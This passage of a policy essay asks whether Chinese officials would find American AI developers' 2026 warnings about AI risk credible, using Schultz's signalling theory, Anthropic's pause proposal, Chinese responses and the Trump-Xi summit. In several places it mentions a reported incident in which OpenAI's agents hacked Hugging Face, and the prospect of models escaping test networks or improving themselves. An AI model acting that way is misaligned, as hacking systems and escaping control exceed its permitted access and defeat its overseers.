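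The argument depends on strong assumptions, which Levy and Mabe examine in *Politically Motivated Opposition to War*. The opposition has to know as much as the government about how a war would go. It also has to refuse its support sometimes, because a rival learns nothing from the support of an opposition that backs the government in every crisis.

### Are AI developers like an opposition party?

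Schultz's argument could apply to AI if the US government told China that the technology was dangerous and that both countries should slow down. American developers would then play the role of the opposition. They know more about their models than the government does, and slowing down would cost them sales, so their agreement should make the government's message more believable.

But the developers also compete with Chinese companies and would gain if those companies slowed down. The US government wants that too, and Schultz's argument works only when the developers and the government have conflicting interests.

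Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September showed the shared interest clearly. He proposed a "speed limit" for both countries, but he also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", as The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. An American legislator could see an executive offering to restrain his own company, while a Chinese official would see him asking for help against his competitors.

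The effect of developers' warnings on another government depends on what it thinks their motives are. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a grave risk. She expects the US government to issue a warning 60% of the time if the risk is grave and 30% of the time if it is not, since it would like China to slow down either way. A warning from Washington raises her estimate to 18%. American developers then give the same warning. If she thinks of them as businesses that hate limits, she might expect them to agree 50% of the time if the risk is grave and 10% if it is not, and her estimate rises to 53%. If she thinks they want to hold China back, she might expect them to agree 40% of the time even if the risk is not grave, and her estimate rises only to 22%.

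Warnings should therefore be most informative to Beijing when they come with limits on American companies alone. When OpenAI paused parts of its training after the Hugging Face hack, it asked nothing of China and gave Chinese developers a little time to catch up. In a later essay, Amodei proposed a wait between models that would also restrict American companies first.

### Anthropic's June proposal, as seen from Shanghai

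Anthropic had made a more detailed offer on 4 June. Its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, argued that AI might become able to design and build its own successors, which could increase the risk of people losing control. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* explains that developers would need a way to check that their rivals abroad had slowed or stopped. Otherwise the least cautious companies could catch up, or a dishonest one could secretly get ahead.

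That same week, OpenAI argued that "democratic governments" should set the rules. That may have reassured Americans who distrust Anthropic, but it left no obvious role for China's government.

Two weeks later, researchers at a Fudan University governance centre in Shanghai published a long response, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). They recognised that Anthropic wanted a collective pause that included China and did not propose to stop alone. But they noted that the company had confidentially filed to sell shares three days before it published the proposal, and that Amodei had not signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. Anthropic's evidence of danger could also impress investors. For instance, it said that Mythos Preview had made some code run 52 times faster.

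American critics had made much the same complaints. The researchers quoted several, including David Sacks and Sam Altman, who had accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". They also cited Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, who both thought Anthropic had exaggerated how close AI was to improving itself. Schultz's model predicts roughly this when people at home object to a message, because foreign readers can use their objections. By September Altman had changed his position and agreed with Amodei about slowing down. That should therefore have mattered in Shanghai, although the two still shared an interest in China slowing down.

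Anthropic's work for American security agencies gives foreign governments another reason to doubt its warnings. The Fudan researchers cited a Financial Times report that the company had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency (NSA), partly to help it design offensive cyber operations. They also noted that Anthropic's two main restrictions on military use, against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, mostly protect people in the United States. A company can sincerely fear losing control of AI while helping its own government spy on others, but a Chinese official could hardly treat it as a neutral source.

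The researchers' practical objections would apply even if Anthropic had no such ties. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a company can train a model inside a private data centre, and outsiders can't easily detect a better algorithm. No independent body exists to do the checking. By the time countries had negotiated a treaty, developers might be several generations of models ahead. Anthropic itself had conceded that a pause in AI would be harder to verify than nuclear arms control.

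### What Chinese officials objected to

China's Foreign Ministry responded on 14 September to that month's calls from heads of leading AI companies for slower development. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering", confrontation and cutthroat rivalry would only hinder international efforts to govern AI, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). An English-speaking reader could easily conclude that Beijing thought the danger was invented.

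The Chinese version is more ambiguous. Sputnik's *中國外交部：散播各種威脅敘事只會干擾人工智能全球治理進程* (2026), a report by the Russian state news outlet, includes the reporter's question, which mentioned both the call for a slowdown and the claim that China's strength in AI could threaten American national security. Guo's phrase literally means "spreading various threat narratives", which could refer to a threat from AI, from China or both. ABC13 Houston's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, presents his remark as a reply to Amodei's request to restrict China. However, the ministry itself used the word "fear-mongering" in English, so it was not just a journalist's translation.

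Other official statements suggest that Beijing accepts that some of the danger is real but distrusts the proposed remedy. In July, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. Around the start of September, a post by the state broadcaster CCTV set out two principles for talks with the United States, which many observers took to be Beijing's conditions. The two sides would have to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and Washington would first have to prove that any rules worked on its own companies. The post singled out Anthropic and asked for third-party audits.

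The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute in Washington, suggests why Beijing might combine these positions. The Communist Party probably thinks it has Chinese developers under control, and sees more danger in an American company that rushes out a model under pressure from investors. If this guess is right, Chinese officials could believe much of what American insiders say about their own companies and still see no reason to slow down Chinese developers.

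### Scholars, scientists and companies in China

Several Chinese scholars have interpreted the warnings as part of a contest between the United States and China. Qi (2026), in the state-run Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports Chinese experts' view that Americans who want a slowdown and those who reject one both aim to contain China. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reports that Babic, a University of Hong Kong professor, called Amodei's essay "self-serving editorializing" that came just as the American lead was shrinking.

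A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, was less dismissive. It argued that the Hugging Face hack made communication with the United States more vital, and criticised China for not publishing a clear agenda for the talks. The hack persuaded the writer of the need for dialogue, much as it had affected the American focus groups who heard about it in August.

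Some prominent Chinese scientists were worried long before the hack. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the concern to a small group in the late 2010s. Its best-known members now include Andrew Yao, the only winner in China of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, and Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, are also influential in the field. In February 2025 they helped launch the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and research centres that describes itself as China's counterpart to bodies like AISI.

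Chinese experts took part in the 2023 Bletchley summit and signed the statement on extinction. Singer and colleagues think this helped make AI safety a respectable policy concern in China, though one that still ranks below economic growth. If so, the statement, which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, had some influence in Beijing, but through the Chinese scientists who signed it. They could explain the danger to their own officials without being suspected of wanting to preserve an American lead.

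Their influence on Chinese policy is limited. As of June 2025, the association mainly represented China abroad and did not appear to test models itself, although some of its members did. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed it largely to gain a voice in international discussions.

China's companies are harder to judge. The government reviews their models for safety and unwelcome content before release. But Hajdari reports that, according to industry observers, many Chinese developers lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on making their models more capable. They may still think the danger is real, since American companies that warn about it also keep releasing stronger models.

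### The Security Council and the summit

On 23 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face warned ambassadors about AI's risks in a briefing to the United Nations Security Council, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). China is a permanent member of the council. Hugging Face was probably the most useful witness for a sceptical ambassador, because OpenAI's agents had hacked it and it had no reason to help OpenAI exaggerate or play down the incident. However, it is also an American company.

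Trump and Xi met at the White House the next day. Bessent had already discussed AI with Chinese officials because the two presidents had agreed in May to start a dialogue between their governments. On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Xi said both countries had a responsibility to ensure AI "is always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes this as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed the executives' warnings.

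Xi risked little by saying this, since he had said almost the same thing in July and his words did not commit China to any limit. He talks about human control of AI while China tries to catch up, so American officials have as much reason to doubt him as Chinese officials have to doubt Amodei.

The summit did produce an agreement on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are nearly identical. The two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange planned for November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's text called it AI.

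Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. For instance, the published terms don't indicate whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing that OpenAI's agents hacked an American company. To define an incident, the two governments would also have to settle part of CCTV's first condition, the line between a security threat and ordinary competition.

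China may have agreed to the channel for reasons unrelated to the warnings. It seemed to treat an earlier AI dialogue largely as a way to stabilise relations, while the United States approached it as a matter of national security and risk management, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit also sped up separate work on communication in military crises. The AI channel was therefore one of several steps to keep disputes from escalating.

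Within a week, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2 October 2026). An emergency channel can exist without broader cooperation, but his refusal made a joint slowdown look even less likely.

### When the president contradicts the developers

Schultz wrote about governments that make a threat and an opposition that either supports it or objects. In the United States in 2026, the companies gave the warning and the president called it a hoax. His government was also promoting the companies' products abroad. In July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to describe American AI products as the best available and to push back against talk of a US "kill switch", according to a Reuters report that Hajdari cites.

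Trump's denial of the danger is evidence against one Chinese suspicion, that Washington and the companies are using the warnings together to trick China into slowing down. If they were, he would probably repeat the warnings or at least keep quiet. Someone in Beijing might start out thinking that a joint plot is 50% likely, and that Trump would have a 10% chance of denying the danger if there was a plot and a 50% chance if there wasn't. His denial would then lower her estimate of a plot to about 17%. She couldn't tell from it whether the companies were exaggerating for their own reasons.

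The experts in Global Times avoided this conclusion by arguing that both American camps want to contain China. They had some evidence, since Amodei and Bessent both said the United States should stay ahead. But their theory would have explained Trump's agreement as well as it explains his denial, so neither response would be evidence for it.

Trump's denial is also weak evidence that AI is safe. He had economic and political reasons to want the boom to continue, so a foreign official would expect him to play down the danger whether or not it was real. She could learn more from his administration's actions. In June it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's strongest models, which suggests that it took the models' cyber abilities seriously. But a government that simply wanted an advantage would also keep a powerful tool from foreigners.

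For an official deciding whether China should slow down, the denial matters more as a guide to American policy. She could believe everything in Amodei's essay and still expect the United States to keep going, because its president had said it would. Bessent had used the same reasoning about China. Each government can cite the other's refusal to slow down to justify its own, even if officials on both sides privately accept the warnings.

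### What might persuade a sceptical government

Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, has argued that a good way to influence China is "just to honestly show what we're observing". She called the Hugging Face hack the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. The Center for American Progress proposed that American officials open the September talks with a technical briefing on the hack and let the Chinese side ask questions. Chinese experts could then judge the records, though they would still have to trust that the Americans had left nothing out.

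Joint testing would deal with part of that problem. CCTV's post raised the idea of jointly testing capabilities that could cause serious harm, and the Center for American Progress wanted a working group to explore what that would involve. But Paul Triolo, a technology policy adviser at the consultancy DGA, told Forlini that the two countries did not yet agree on which models to test or how.

The two countries could start with models that anyone can download, which include many of China's best. If testers in London got one of these models to break out of a practice network, testers in Beijing could repeat the test without either government having to trust the other. But the warnings of 2026 mostly concern closed American models, and Chinese testers would need the companies' permission to examine those models with their safeguards removed. Washington would probably object, because testers who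 measure how well a model can attack computer networks also learn something about attacking them.

Until joint tests exist, Chinese officials may learn more from AISI's published results than from American executives. Britain is not neutral, since it is a close American ally and hosts much of Google DeepMind. But it has less to gain than the United States from stopping the AI race where it stands, and in August AISI described actions by American models that reflected badly on their developers. Amodei's essay gives Chinese officials little further reason to trust those results, especially if they believe he wants to hold China back.

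Verifying a slowdown is a separate problem from proving the danger. If inspectors confirmed that American companies had stopped training larger models, China would have evidence that it could slow down without being cheated, but not that it needed to. Anthropic's June proposal depends on both verification and proof of the danger. The Fudan researchers concentrated on the obstacles to verification, which even sincere warnings cannot remove.

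A warning from a leading Chinese developer could do more to convince Beijing that the danger is real than another American warning would. Such a company would have reason to resist limits at home and nothing to gain from protecting an American lead, so it would fit Schultz's argument much better than Anthropic does. Chinese officials could also question its staff and inspect its models.

Americans would find the same warning harder to interpret if it came from a Chinese company. Schultz stresses that an opposition's support is convincing because it is freely given, whereas authoritarian governments can coerce people into agreeing with them. If a Chinese company repeated Xi's line on human control, Washington could not easily tell whether the company's engineers feared the technology or were obeying the government. If a Chinese developer warned about its own model after the government had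 approved it for release, the warning would be much harder to dismiss.
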